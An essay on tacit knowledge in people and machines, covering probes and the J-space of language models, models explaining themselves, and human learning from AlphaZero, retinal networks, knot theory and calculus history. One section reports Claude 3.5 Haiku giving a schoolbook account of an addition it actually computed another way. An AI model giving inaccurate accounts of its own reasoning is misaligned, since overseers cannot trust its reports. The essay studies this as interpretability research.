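A probe learns from examples that people have labelled, so it might contribute knowledge of its own. To limit this, Gekhman and colleagues used a probe that only computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability, which leaves it little room to store facts. They also trained it on different questions from those in the test. The probe could not have learnt who makes the Volvo B58 from its training questions, so that information must have come from Gemma's activations, unless the probe was using some other clue.

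A probe could rank the added answers highly just because it prefers the style of names in the database they came from. Adding wrong answers from the same database would help to expose this. Researchers can also train a probe of the same kind on random labels, as John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. If it learns those just as well, the original probe's success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

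Training may also explain part of the gap. The probe learned from about 2,000 questions how to recognize right answers from the model's internal states, while the external scores came from the model without comparable training. Some of the 40% gap might therefore disappear if the model were trained to express the information it has.

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is there, as with the search for the force in Liu's networks. For Evans and Davies, information counts as tacit knowledge only if it also causes the right behaviour, and in the 9% of questions the model never produced the right answer. This does not refute the result of Gekhman and colleagues, who define knowledge by what a score can rank, but it is a good reason not to equate hidden knowledge with tacit knowledge. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information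 and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a method for finding what a model is poised to put into words, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to several Claude models developed by their company, Anthropic. The method needs no labelled right answers, so it avoids one of the main worries about probes.

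A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it has a long list of numbers for every word. If researchers change these numbers slightly at a middle layer, the change passes through the later layers and makes certain words more or less likely, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these effects across 1,000 texts and averaged them. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian, hence the name *Jacobian lens*. If $h$ is the list of numbers at the middle layer, $J$ the averaged table, and $W$ the table that the model uses to turn its final numbers into scores for words, then, apart from a rescaling step,

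$$\text{word scores}=W\,J\,h .$$

The words with the highest scores are those that $h$ tends to make the model produce. In a single text, a word may get a high number for reasons specific to that text, but averaging across texts removes most of this effect.

For example, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 such prompts, so the model usually relied on the unspoken word.

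The *J-space* is the part of the activations that a few of these word patterns can account for. It typically contains about 25 active words at a time and never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Even in the model's full internal pattern for a single concept, about 93% of the variation lay outside the J-space, but that part had little effect on what the model reported. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the part outside did so in 5%.

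Variation does not measure knowledge, so it does not follow that a model can put less than a tenth of its knowledge into words. In a recording of someone reading out a telephone number, much of the variation in the sound may come from her accent and the background noise, though neither affects the digits. The lens also finds only concepts whose names are a single item in the model's vocabulary, so something outside the J-space may still be nameable in two words.

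Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten most active word patterns at each position, leaving out any words the model was about to produce. Under the strongest suppression, Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, like the spider one. It also fell well below a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, at translating, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets. It did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. Its performance on arithmetic problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, probably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

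The clearest case of something like tacit knowledge involves line length. When the model continued a text with short lines, it broke each line at roughly the right place, so it must have been tracking the length in some form. But no numbers appeared in the J-space, and an intervention that would change any numbers there from the forties to the sixties did not affect where the line ended. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. The same intervention made it answer 65.

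On Evans's test, the count behaves like tacit knowledge when the model is only breaking lines, and more like a belief once someone has asked about it. The model could then also use it for another purpose, such as giving the first letter of the number. The J-space therefore shows what a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, which can change with the question. The length of a line seems to belong in the first section's table, in the row for knowledge that people leave unsaid because nobody asked.

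Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired this research. It holds that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, including speech, and that most processing happens without information being shared this way. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the J-space a landmark but list important differences between Claude and the brain. Claude has no loops of self-sustaining activity, no body and no lasting memory of events. People can hold only three or four items in mind. Claude's 25 active words seem to form only about six ideas, but it is unclear whether its limits resemble those of people.

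They also suggested new tests. In one, the model read a passage about croissants and the Louvre, which implied France, and had to name any other country. Suppressing "France" in the early layers of the J-space made the model fail about five times as often, but had almost no effect when the task was to name France. So the model depended on this early activity to avoid the word but not to produce it.

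Dehaene and Naccache exchanged drafts and ideas with the Anthropic team, and the findings support their own theory, so their praise is not fully independent. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. Another group of commentators in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) regard the results as important but remain very uncertain whether language models have experiences, a question that having information available for speech does not settle.

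### When models explain themselves

A model can also have information available to report and still give an inaccurate account of how it reached its answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in 2025 by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

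The model had probably learnt to explain addition from people's explanations, and learnt to add separately. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may have explained their choice of stockings in a similar way. The model's explanation describes a correct way to add, so anyone who checked it with pencil and paper would get 95 and could easily conclude that the model had added the numbers that way too.

A model might still report some parts of a calculation correctly. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum $(4+17)\times2+7$, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. If the model reported those three numbers as its steps, the report would be accurate even if the model could not explain how it added 4 and 17.

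Models do better at describing tendencies they acquired in training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on many examples of choosing the riskier option. The examples never described this as risk-taking, but when the researchers asked the model about its attitude, it chose words such as "bold". Another model they trained to write code with security flaws described its code as insecure.

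Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested more detailed reports in the same year. They trained models to choose between options such as flats or holidays using random weights, for example one for natural light and another for quiet surroundings. The models could then state these weights fairly accurately without having been told them. When psychologists asked the stockbrokers described earlier much the same question, the brokers' stated weights matched their decisions poorly. Training the models to explain their choices made their reports more accurate, even for some choices the researchers had not trained them to make.

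These reports are accurate, but they may not come from a model examining its own decisions. Someone who has had a few drinks may take more risks and describe herself as daring, because the alcohol affects both. Atticus Wang and colleagues studied experiments in which a model learns something its training examples only imply. They found in 2025 that, in many of these, the training mainly adds one constant pattern to the model's activations, which pushes it towards a general concept. A pattern for boldness could change both what the model chooses and how it describes itself. The description would be true, and would change if the training changed, but it would not show how the model weighs up a particular choice. This explanation is less convincing for Plunkett's experiment, where the models had to report several different weights.

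Researchers can test more directly whether a model's report depends on its internal state by changing that state. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that they might have inserted a thought into its activations and asked what it noticed. When they inserted the J-space pattern for a word such as "lightning", the model named the word in most trials. It rarely did when they inserted the part of a concept that lies outside the J-space, even at several times the strength. This is good evidence that some reports depend on what is in the J-space at the time, although naming an inserted word is much easier than explaining a calculation.

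In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues tried to train models to explain their own computations. They used existing methods of analysing networks to work out, for example, what a pattern of activity represents or which words in a question affected the answer. They then wrote up tens of thousands of these results as explanations and trained models on them. The models learnt to explain new cases to some extent, and a model generally explained itself better than another model did, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that outsiders lack. But Li and colleagues could score the explanations only against the results of those same methods, and if a method gives incorrect results, a model trained on them will learn to repeat the mistake.

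## Making machine discoveries understandable to people

When a model can't produce a reliable explanation of how it works, people can study it from outside and try to pass on what they find. This may be a set of examples, a list of features, a rule or a theorem, but it helps only if other people can use it. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought programmers should take account of this from the start. Michie (1982) discussed the idea as the *human window* in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*. A program lies inside the window if a person could follow it with ordinary human memory and calculating speed.

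### Perfect play without reasons

Michie's favourite test case was the chess endgame. An endgame table lists every position that can arise with a few given pieces and the best move in each. In the 1970s Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories made one for king and queen against king and rook, which has about four million positions. *Human Window on the World* (1985) explains that Thompson had the machine work backwards, finding for each position the best move that could have led to it.

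The side with the queen can win from almost every position, and chess masters could normally do so against any human opponent. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to win against Thompson's table. They wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but could not get them from Thompson or the program, because the table contained only moves.

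In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino compare the table with a program at the opposite extreme, which contains only the rules of chess and works out everything else by looking ahead. The table needs a great deal of memory and almost no calculation. Someone who learnt one entry a minute for eight hours a day would take about 23 years to memorise it. The other program is short but needs a great deal of calculation. If one side has 20 possible moves at each turn and the other has five, looking three moves ahead for each side means examining $(20\times5)^3$, or a million, lines of play.

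A person could play perfectly from a printed copy of the table by looking up each move, but would not understand the moves. She could easily understand the rules of chess, but could not carry out the search. The human window lies between these extremes and contains the programs that people can both understand and carry out. For this endgame, such a program might divide the win into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and look ahead only far enough to finish the current stage.

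Michie cared about making machine discoveries understandable because people have to supervise machines. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its operators on to take over if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing, so they interfered when it was working well. After they learnt not to interfere, they failed to intervene when they were needed.

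People can still learn something by playing against a table. Walter Browne, an American grandmaster, bet that he could beat Thompson's program within 50 moves, the limit the rules of chess allow without a capture or a pawn move. He failed, studied the endgame, and tried again. This time he captured the rook on the fiftieth move, though perfect play would have taken only 31 moves.

Harder endgames gave worse results. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that A. J. Roycroft, the leading scholar of endgames, studied two bishops against a knight and mastered only part of it. They then turned to two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions, and asked 13 grandmasters to divide one of the longest wins in the table into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie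 suspected that the problem had awed the other ten, though those grandmasters may simply have been busy. They used the term "ultra-complex" for subjects for which people have no effective concepts, and they hoped that machines could invent such concepts and teach them to people.

### Rules that a machine can teach

In 1988 Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong one if it also expresses what it has learnt in symbolic form. It meets the ultra-strong one if it also teaches people what it has learnt, so that they do better than people who have studied only the data.

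Thirty years later, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested the third standard in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), as they knew of no documented attempt to do so. They used Metagol, a program that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. The examples came from an invented branch of chemistry, in which some pairs of substances reacted "exothermically" and others did not. Metagol found four rules, which together mean that $X$ and $Y$ react if $X$ is linked to some third substance $Z$ and $Z$ is linked to $Y$. Each link can be either of two kinds. This is a disguised version of the relation between a grandparent and a grandchild, with the two kinds of link standing for "father of" and "mother of".

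The researchers tested 43 students who knew some logic and programming. They first asked 22 of them to find the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one got it right. The 21 who didn't find the rule then averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about which substances react. Guessing on the five yes-or-no questions alone would have given them a higher average, so many probably left questions unanswered. After reading Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24. The remaining 21 students, who saw the rules without attempting the puzzle first, averaged 4.33, so practice on the questions can't account for most of the improvement.

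This meets Michie's standard, but in an easy case. The rules were short, the students could read the notation, and the researchers knew the answer before Metagol produced it. The session took about 20 minutes, so the students might have found the rule with more time.

In another experiment, 78 students worked with rules for family relations. Those who recognised a rule and gave it the right name answered more questions correctly. For the rule that defines an ancestor, they averaged 5.75 out of 7, while those who gave it a wrong name averaged 3.08. The name may have helped them use the rule, or they may already have understood it better.

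A rule outside the human window can harm people's performance. In 2021 Lun Ai, Muggleton and others taught people a simple two-player game using strategies that a program had learnt. Compared with people who learnt on their own, those given strategies simple enough to follow did better, and those given strategies that were too demanding did worse.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Unlike Metagol, which produces rules, most powerful programs produce only weights. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learnt by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for ideas that grandmasters did not have but could learn.

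They first looked for concepts as directions in the network's activations. Every chess position produces a long list of activations, $h$. A direction is another list of the same length, $v$, and multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives a score, $v\cdot h$, for how strongly the position shows the concept. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it examines many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it had rejected, and searched for a direction that satisfied

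$$v\cdot h_{\text{preferred}}>v\cdot h_{\text{rejected}}$$

at each step, with as few non-zero numbers in $v$ as possible. For example, suppose there were only three activations. If the preferred positions gave (2, 5, 1) and (3, 1, 4), and their rejected counterparts gave (1, 4, 3) and (0, 2, 2), then only the first number would be higher in both preferred positions. The simplest direction would be (1, 0, 0). To make it likely that the concepts were advanced ones, the researchers used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero had chosen different moves.

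This search yielded many directions, most of them useless. The researchers then checked whether another network could learn the concept each one represented. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves from the final version in positions showing the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on others. If this training helped no more than training on unrelated positions, they discarded the concept.

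The third step was to discard concepts that people already seemed to have. The researchers collected the activations AlphaZero's network produces for positions from its own games and, separately, for positions from games between strong human players. They found the most common patterns in each set and tried to rebuild the concept's direction from them. They kept the concept if the patterns from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately than those from the human games. Some players may still know a concept that passes this test, since the comparison covers only what shows up in the games.

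Finally, they chose the highest-scoring positions for each remaining concept and turned them into puzzles. Four leading grandmasters solved a set of puzzles without help, studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's moves, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
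|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each attempted few puzzles. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per phase for the first three and 16 for the fourth, which would mean gains of five, three, two and one puzzles. Luck alone will often make a player with a one-in-three chance of solving each puzzle score two higher or lower on a second set of 12. Only the first grandmaster's gain is hard to explain this way. If studying had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or decline, there would still be a one-in-sixteen chance that all four improved.

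The study also had no control group, so the grandmasters may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier or because they had got used to the kind of answer the researchers wanted. A useful control would have been other grandmasters studying AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts. If they had improved just as much, the concepts would not explain the improvement.

The grandmasters were given a handful of positions and moves, but never a definition of any concept. The researchers had identified each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, which no player could use. Schut and colleagues can describe some of AlphaZero's plans in ordinary chess terms, but these descriptions are their own interpretation of the examples. A grandmaster who improved may have learnt the concept, part of it, or a different idea that happens to lead to the same moves. The study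 therefore gives modest evidence that the best players can learn something from AlphaZero, but whatever they learnt remained as tacit as before. The later journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search for new concepts to looking for a needle in a haystack.

Evidence from Go is broader, though less direct. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The moves became markedly better after programs began to beat the best players in 2016, and players tried more new ones. Most of the players were learning as the grandmasters did, by studying what strong programs played.

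### Telling sex from a photograph of the eye

Doctors photograph the retina, at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could predict a patient's sex from such a photograph. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network identified which was which 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known of any visible difference.

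The result met some early doubt. In the letter *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated it. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then trained their own network, described in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, it was 86.5% accurate, but 78.6% accurate on photographs from another source. Men's and women's retinas evidently do differ, but a network can also learn peculiarities of one collection of photographs.

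In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues tried to turn this ability into something doctors could use. They trained a network to predict sex, then made heat maps, which colour the parts of each photograph that most affected the network's answer. Because the maps showed only where to look, people had to study them and guess what the differences were. The team listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes and measured each in a new set of photographs. Nine were significant, and five of those were significant again in a third set. In men, the blood vessels of the retina were longer, branched more, had more junctions and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic nerve was also darker.

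Testing twice matters because, with 14 guesses, one could easily pass a single test by chance. If none of the differences were real, and each test had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, an average of 0.7 guesses would pass the first test and about 0.035 would pass both.

The team then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors had done no better than chance, and no better than 31 people without medical training. Afterwards they did much better. The effect size was $d=2.63$, which means their improvement was 2.63 times the typical variation in scores. This is a very large effect by the standards of psychology, but we can't tell from it how many eyes the doctors got right. If scores typically varied by five percentage points, for instance, the improvement would be about 13 points.

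So people who started with no ability gained some by using features they could name, but the network may not rely on those features. Delavari's team found them by looking at heat maps and confirmed them by measuring eyes, and neither step shows that the network measures the length of blood vessels. The review reports different findings for other networks. Korot's network depended heavily on the fovea, the small central area of sharpest vision, while another study emphasised the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

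Nobody has yet explained how the best networks tell men's eyes from women's so well. In 2020, Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues combined measurements of visible features in a formula that ranked a man's and a woman's eye correctly about 78% of the time, compared with the 97% that Poplin's team reported for its network. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a study from the Japanese island of Kumejima, still describes the features behind the networks' success as elusive, even with heat maps and measurements.

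*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) has since applied the approach to diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors do not currently take a patient's sex into account when they diagnose or treat it, except in pregnancy. The researchers selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women matched in age, ethnicity and severity of disease. Networks could still tell the sexes apart better than chance. The heat maps highlighted the central retina in women and the optic disc and blood vessels in men, which suggests that the disease may look different in the two sexes. This is still only a hypothesis, as the 14 guesses were before anyone measured them.

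### From a correlation to a theorem about knots

Mathematics allows a stricter check than new photographs do. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby on knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a knotted string with its ends joined. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however you bend or stretch the loop without cutting it.

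Some invariants come from algebra, such as the signature, $\sigma$, a whole number that roughly reflects how the knot twists. Others come from geometry. The space around most knots has a natural curved shape with a definite volume, and mathematicians can measure distances and angles in it. Juhász and Lackenby suspected that the two kinds of invariant were connected but did not know how.

The team trained a network to predict the signature of a knot from its geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for a simple guess, so there had to be some connection. To find out which inputs mattered, they worked out how much the network's error $L$ changed when each input $x_i$ changed slightly, and averaged the result over $N$ knots:

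$$r_i=\frac1N\sum_{\text{knots}}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Three inputs stood out. They all describe the boundary of the space, close to the knot: two of them give the distance and direction of a trip once around the string ($\mu$, a complex number), and the third gives the length of a trip along it ($\lambda$). The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, which they named the natural slope:

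$$\text{slope}=\operatorname{Re}\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right).$$

When they plotted each knot's slope against its signature, the points lay close to a straight line, with the knot's slope about twice its signature. Both are zero for the figure-eight knot, the simplest knot with this kind of geometry.

The first conjecture was that the difference could never be much larger than the volume of the space. In symbols, there would be constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that every such knot satisfied

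$$|2\sigma-\text{slope}|<c_1\,\text{vol}+c_2 .$$

Several large collections of knots agreed with it. Then the mathematicians constructed knots that broke it.

This can happen when part of a knot is twisted. If three strands that run in the same direction are given $q$ full twists, the slope changes in size by about $9q$ but twice the signature changes by only about $8q$, so the difference between them grows by about one with every twist. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists there are, so with enough twists the difference exceeds any bound based on the volume alone. Knots like this are rare in a random sample, which is why the problem had not appeared in the data.

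As the twists accumulate, the space around the knot also develops a very short loop. The mathematicians therefore added a quantity called the injectivity radius ($\text{inj}$), which becomes small when such a loop exists. They proved that for some constant $c$, every knot of this kind satisfies

$$|2\sigma-\text{slope}|\le \frac{c\,\text{vol}}{\text{inj}^3}.$$

Mathematicians wrote the proof of this theorem, and anyone with the training can check it without knowing that a network was involved. Machines now write proofs too. The theorem goes further than the correlation in that it also covers the twisted knots the network had rarely seen.

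The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought reports had exaggerated the network's role. He argued that an ordinary statistical analysis would probably have found the same connection, since only three inputs mattered and the relationship is nearly a straight line. He seems right about this example. People could probably explain the network's success so well because the pattern was simple once someone knew which quantities to plot. The mathematicians still had to choose the inputs, invent the slope, disprove their own conjecture and find the proof.

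### A detector design that physicists worked out later

In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published gravitational-wave detector designs found by a search program. These detectors measure tiny changes in distance by comparing beams of laser light. The program starts with a large arrangement of lasers, mirrors and other parts, simulates how well it would detect a signal, and adjusts the settings to improve detection, without regard to how a detector is expected to look.

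According to a report in Quanta Magazine that year, the first designs looked like a mess, and the physicists spent months working out why one of them performed so well. The program had added a three-kilometre ring where light circulated before reaching the sensor. They eventually recognised this as a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried.

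Here the machine found a use for an explanation that already existed. Unlike the program, the physicists could refer to the old theory, which gave them a reason to expect the ring to work outside the simulation. Nobody has yet built such a detector. The team published 50 of the best designs so that other physicists could study them.

The cases differ in what people ended up with and in how anyone could tell whether it was right.

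| Case | What the machine had | What people received | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | The best move in four million positions | An opponent to practise against | Playing it again |
| Invented chemistry | Four logical rules | The same four rules | Students' answers to new questions |
| AlphaZero | Directions in its activations | Example positions with moves | New positions, marked by AlphaZero's choices |
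| Retinal photographs | Weights that predict sex | Five named features | Two fresh sets of photographs, then a test of doctors |
| Knots | A learned correlation | A theorem | Proof |
| Gravitational-wave detector | A design with many settings | A known principle that fits it | Simulation and existing theory |

Only the chemistry students received what the machine had learned. In the eye and knot studies, people took the machine's success as a sign that there was something to find, then developed their own explanation. Such an explanation can be true and useful without describing how the machine works. Symbolic regression on planetary orbits falls in between, because a program writes the formula but people recognise it as a law.

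### Patterns with no short description

Some successful patterns may have no explanation that fits inside the human window. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in 1965 that we measure the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program. Most strings do not, as a simple count shows. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ binary digits, but only $2^{n-k}-1$ programs with fewer than $n-k$ digits. So the fraction of strings that a program can shorten by more than $k$ digits is less than

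$$\frac{2^{n-k}}{2^n}=2^{-k}.$$

For ten digits, this is less than one in a thousand. The rest are nearly or completely incompressible.

A network that predicts well on new cases can't have learnt a pattern of this extreme kind, because in such a pattern earlier cases give no information about later ones. There must be some regularity, but its shortest description could still be millions of digits long. This may be true of faces, or of the small differences between male and female retinas that nobody has yet named.

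Chess endgame tables, in contrast, are very simple under Kolmogorov's measure, since a short program containing the rules of chess can regenerate all four million entries. They still lie outside the human window, because the program requires far too much calculation for a person to run and the table is far too large to memorize. People need a single description that is both short and quick to use, which the existence of a short program doesn't guarantee.

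Longer endgames make it doubtful that such a description always exists. With seven pieces on the board, one win takes 549 moves against the best defence. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé, looking at an earlier record of more than 200 moves, thought a grandmaster would understand it no better than someone who had learnt chess the day before. These games may contain ideas that nobody has found, or there may be nothing to them except millions of separate facts that happen to add up to a win.

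It is very hard to tell whether a short description doesn't exist or just hasn't been found. No program can find the shortest description of every string, so a failed search does not show that there was nothing to find. The same problem applies to Michie and Hayes-Michie's category of ultra-complex subjects, because grandmasters may fail to supply concepts that a better method would uncover. Biederman, for example, had puzzled over photographs of chicks for almost twenty years before an expert circled the part that mattered.

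People can also settle for a description that covers most cases. Its usefulness depends on how many correct judgments the task requires. A doctor who judges one photograph with a rule that is right 95% of the time will usually be right. A chess player who needs 50 correct moves in a row to win would succeed with such a rule only about 8% of the time, since $0.95^{50}\approx0.08$.

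## Intuitive ideas that took decades to define exactly

By about 1700 mathematicians could calculate the slope of almost any curve they had a formula for, but it was well into the nineteenth century before anyone could say exactly what a slope at a point was. We know how this case ended, unlike the cases of the editor's taste or the grandmasters' new chess ideas. Someone eventually found the missing concept, so we can compare it with what people had been doing without it. (The bicycle has the opposite history, since engineers had exact equations for its stability long before anyone explained it well in words.)

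The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one *explication*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists the four standards he proposed in 1950. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place. It should also be exact and fruitful, which in mathematics mostly means that people can use it to prove new things. If several candidates meet these three standards equally well, the simplest is best.

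These standards can conflict. Ordinary speakers once counted whales as fish, but biologists adopted a narrower concept of fish because it was more useful to them. Carnap approved of such changes, and he thought that no explication is uniquely correct, so two can exist side by side. The British philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many such problems exist only because the old words were vague. Even if Carnap was right, Strawson's objection is a good reason to check what a new definition leaves out.

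### Infinitesimals

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently in the late seventeenth century. Leibniz reasoned about infinitesimals, which are smaller than any ordinary positive number but not zero. To find the slope of the curve $y=x^2$, he could let $x$ grow by an infinitesimal $dx$ and divide the change in $y$ by the change in $x$:

$$\frac{(x+dx)^2-x^2}{dx}=\frac{2x\,dx+(dx)^2}{dx}=2x+dx .$$

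He then dropped the $dx$ and was left with $2x$, so the slope at $x=3$ is 6.

In 1734 the Irish philosopher George Berkeley attacked this kind of reasoning in *The Analyst*. He objected that it divides by $dx$, which requires $dx$ not to be zero, and then drops $dx$ as if it were zero. He mocked Newton's vanishing quantities as "the ghosts of departed quantities". He accepted that the answers were right, but thought this was because two errors cancelled out.

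Katz and Sherry (2012), in *Leibniz's Infinitesimals*, argue that Leibniz had a better defence than Berkeley allowed. Leibniz had a rule for passing from expressions with infinitesimals to ordinary quantities by discarding terms that are negligible beside the others. On this reading he never claimed that $2x+dx$ and $2x$ were strictly equal, which answers Berkeley's charge of contradiction. But although Leibniz knew how to use infinitesimals, he could not define them or show that any system of numbers obeyed his rules.

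Augustin-Louis Cauchy built calculus around limits in the 1820s, and Karl Weierstrass was teaching the modern definition in Berlin by about 1860. It uses only ordinary numbers. The slope of $x^2$ is $2x$ because, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a $\delta>0$ such that

$$0<|h|<\delta\quad\text{implies}\quad\left|\frac{(x+h)^2-x^2}{h}-2x\right|<\varepsilon .$$

The expression between the bars on the right simplifies to $h$, so $\delta=\varepsilon$ always works. To find the slope at $x=3$ to within 0.001, we can take $h=0.0005$, which gives 6.0005. $h$ is never zero, and no terms have to be dropped.

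The new definition also exposed mistakes. In 1821 Cauchy claimed that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a finite total at every point, the total is continuous too. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826 that the series

$$\sin x-\tfrac12\sin2x+\tfrac13\sin3x-\dots$$

climbs to $\pi/2$ as $x$ approaches $\pi$, then jumps to $-\pi/2$. The closer $x$ is to $\pi$, the more terms it takes to get within a given distance of the total. Cauchy's claim holds if the same number of terms is enough for every $x$, a condition that is easy to miss without exact definitions and easy to write down with them.

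Limits are exact and enormously fruitful, but they replace infinitesimals instead of explaining them. In 1961 the logician Abraham Robinson showed that infinitesimals could be numbers after all. He extended the ordinary numbers to a larger system, the hyperreals, which obey the same rules of algebra and include infinitesimals. Every finite hyperreal is infinitely close to exactly one ordinary number, its *standard part* (st). For any infinitesimal $h$ other than zero, the slope is

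$$\operatorname{st}\!\left(\frac{(x+h)^2-x^2}{h}\right)=\operatorname{st}(2x+h)=2x .$$

Berkeley's objection fails here, because taking the standard part is a separate operation and doesn't require $h$ to be zero.

Robinson's version is closer to what Leibniz did, but its foundations are much more complicated. One way to build the hyperreals is to treat an infinite sequence as a number, so that $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$ becomes an infinitesimal. The sequence $1,-1,1,-1,\dots$ must then equal either 1 or $-1$, so we have to choose whether the odd or the even positions count. Mathematicians can prove that there is a consistent way to make all such choices, but they can't do it by writing one down.

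Historians disagree about which version is the true successor to the early calculus. *19th century real analysis, forward and backward* (2019) presents evidence that Cauchy used infinitesimals systematically and willingly. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) adds that his methods and Leibniz's gave correct results when used according to their own rules. Mikhail Katz co-wrote both works, so they are not independent. Other historians read Cauchy's infinitesimals as variables that shrink towards zero, which is close to the idea of a limit. If Carnap was right that explications can coexist, mathematicians don't need historians to settle this disagreement.

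### The delta function

In the 1890s the English electrical engineer Oliver Heaviside wanted to know what happens in a circuit when someone closes a switch. He described the switch by a step function $H(t)$, which is 0 before time zero and 1 afterwards. He also treated differentiation as a symbol, $p$, that he could multiply and divide by like a number. For a capacitor charging through a resistor, in suitable units, the voltage $v$ satisfies $dv/dt+v=H$. Heaviside would write this as $(p+1)v=H$, divide by $p+1$ and expand the result as a series:

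$$v=\left(\frac1p-\frac1{p^2}+\frac1{p^3}-\dots\right)H=t-\frac{t^2}{2}+\frac{t^3}{6}-\dots=1-e^{-t}.$$

Dividing by $p$ here means integrating from time zero. Substituting the answer into the original equation shows that it is right, but Heaviside could not justify the method to mathematicians. He was unembarrassed and wrote that in mathematics "definitions do not come first, but later on".

The derivative of a step function should be zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. The physicist Paul Dirac introduced such an object into quantum mechanics in 1926 (Teodorescu, Kecs and Toma, 2013, *Introduction to the Distribution Theory*). His delta function $\delta(x)$ is zero except at $x=0$, and the total area under it is 1. No function fits this description, because under the standard theory of integration a single point contributes no area, however high the function is there.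 In 1930 Dirac called it "merely a convenient notation" (quoted in *Paul Dirac's Delta Function*, Galileo Unbound). Physicists could use it to describe a hammer blow or a point charge, but people had to take ad hoc precautions to avoid mistakes with such objects, according to a history from the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr).

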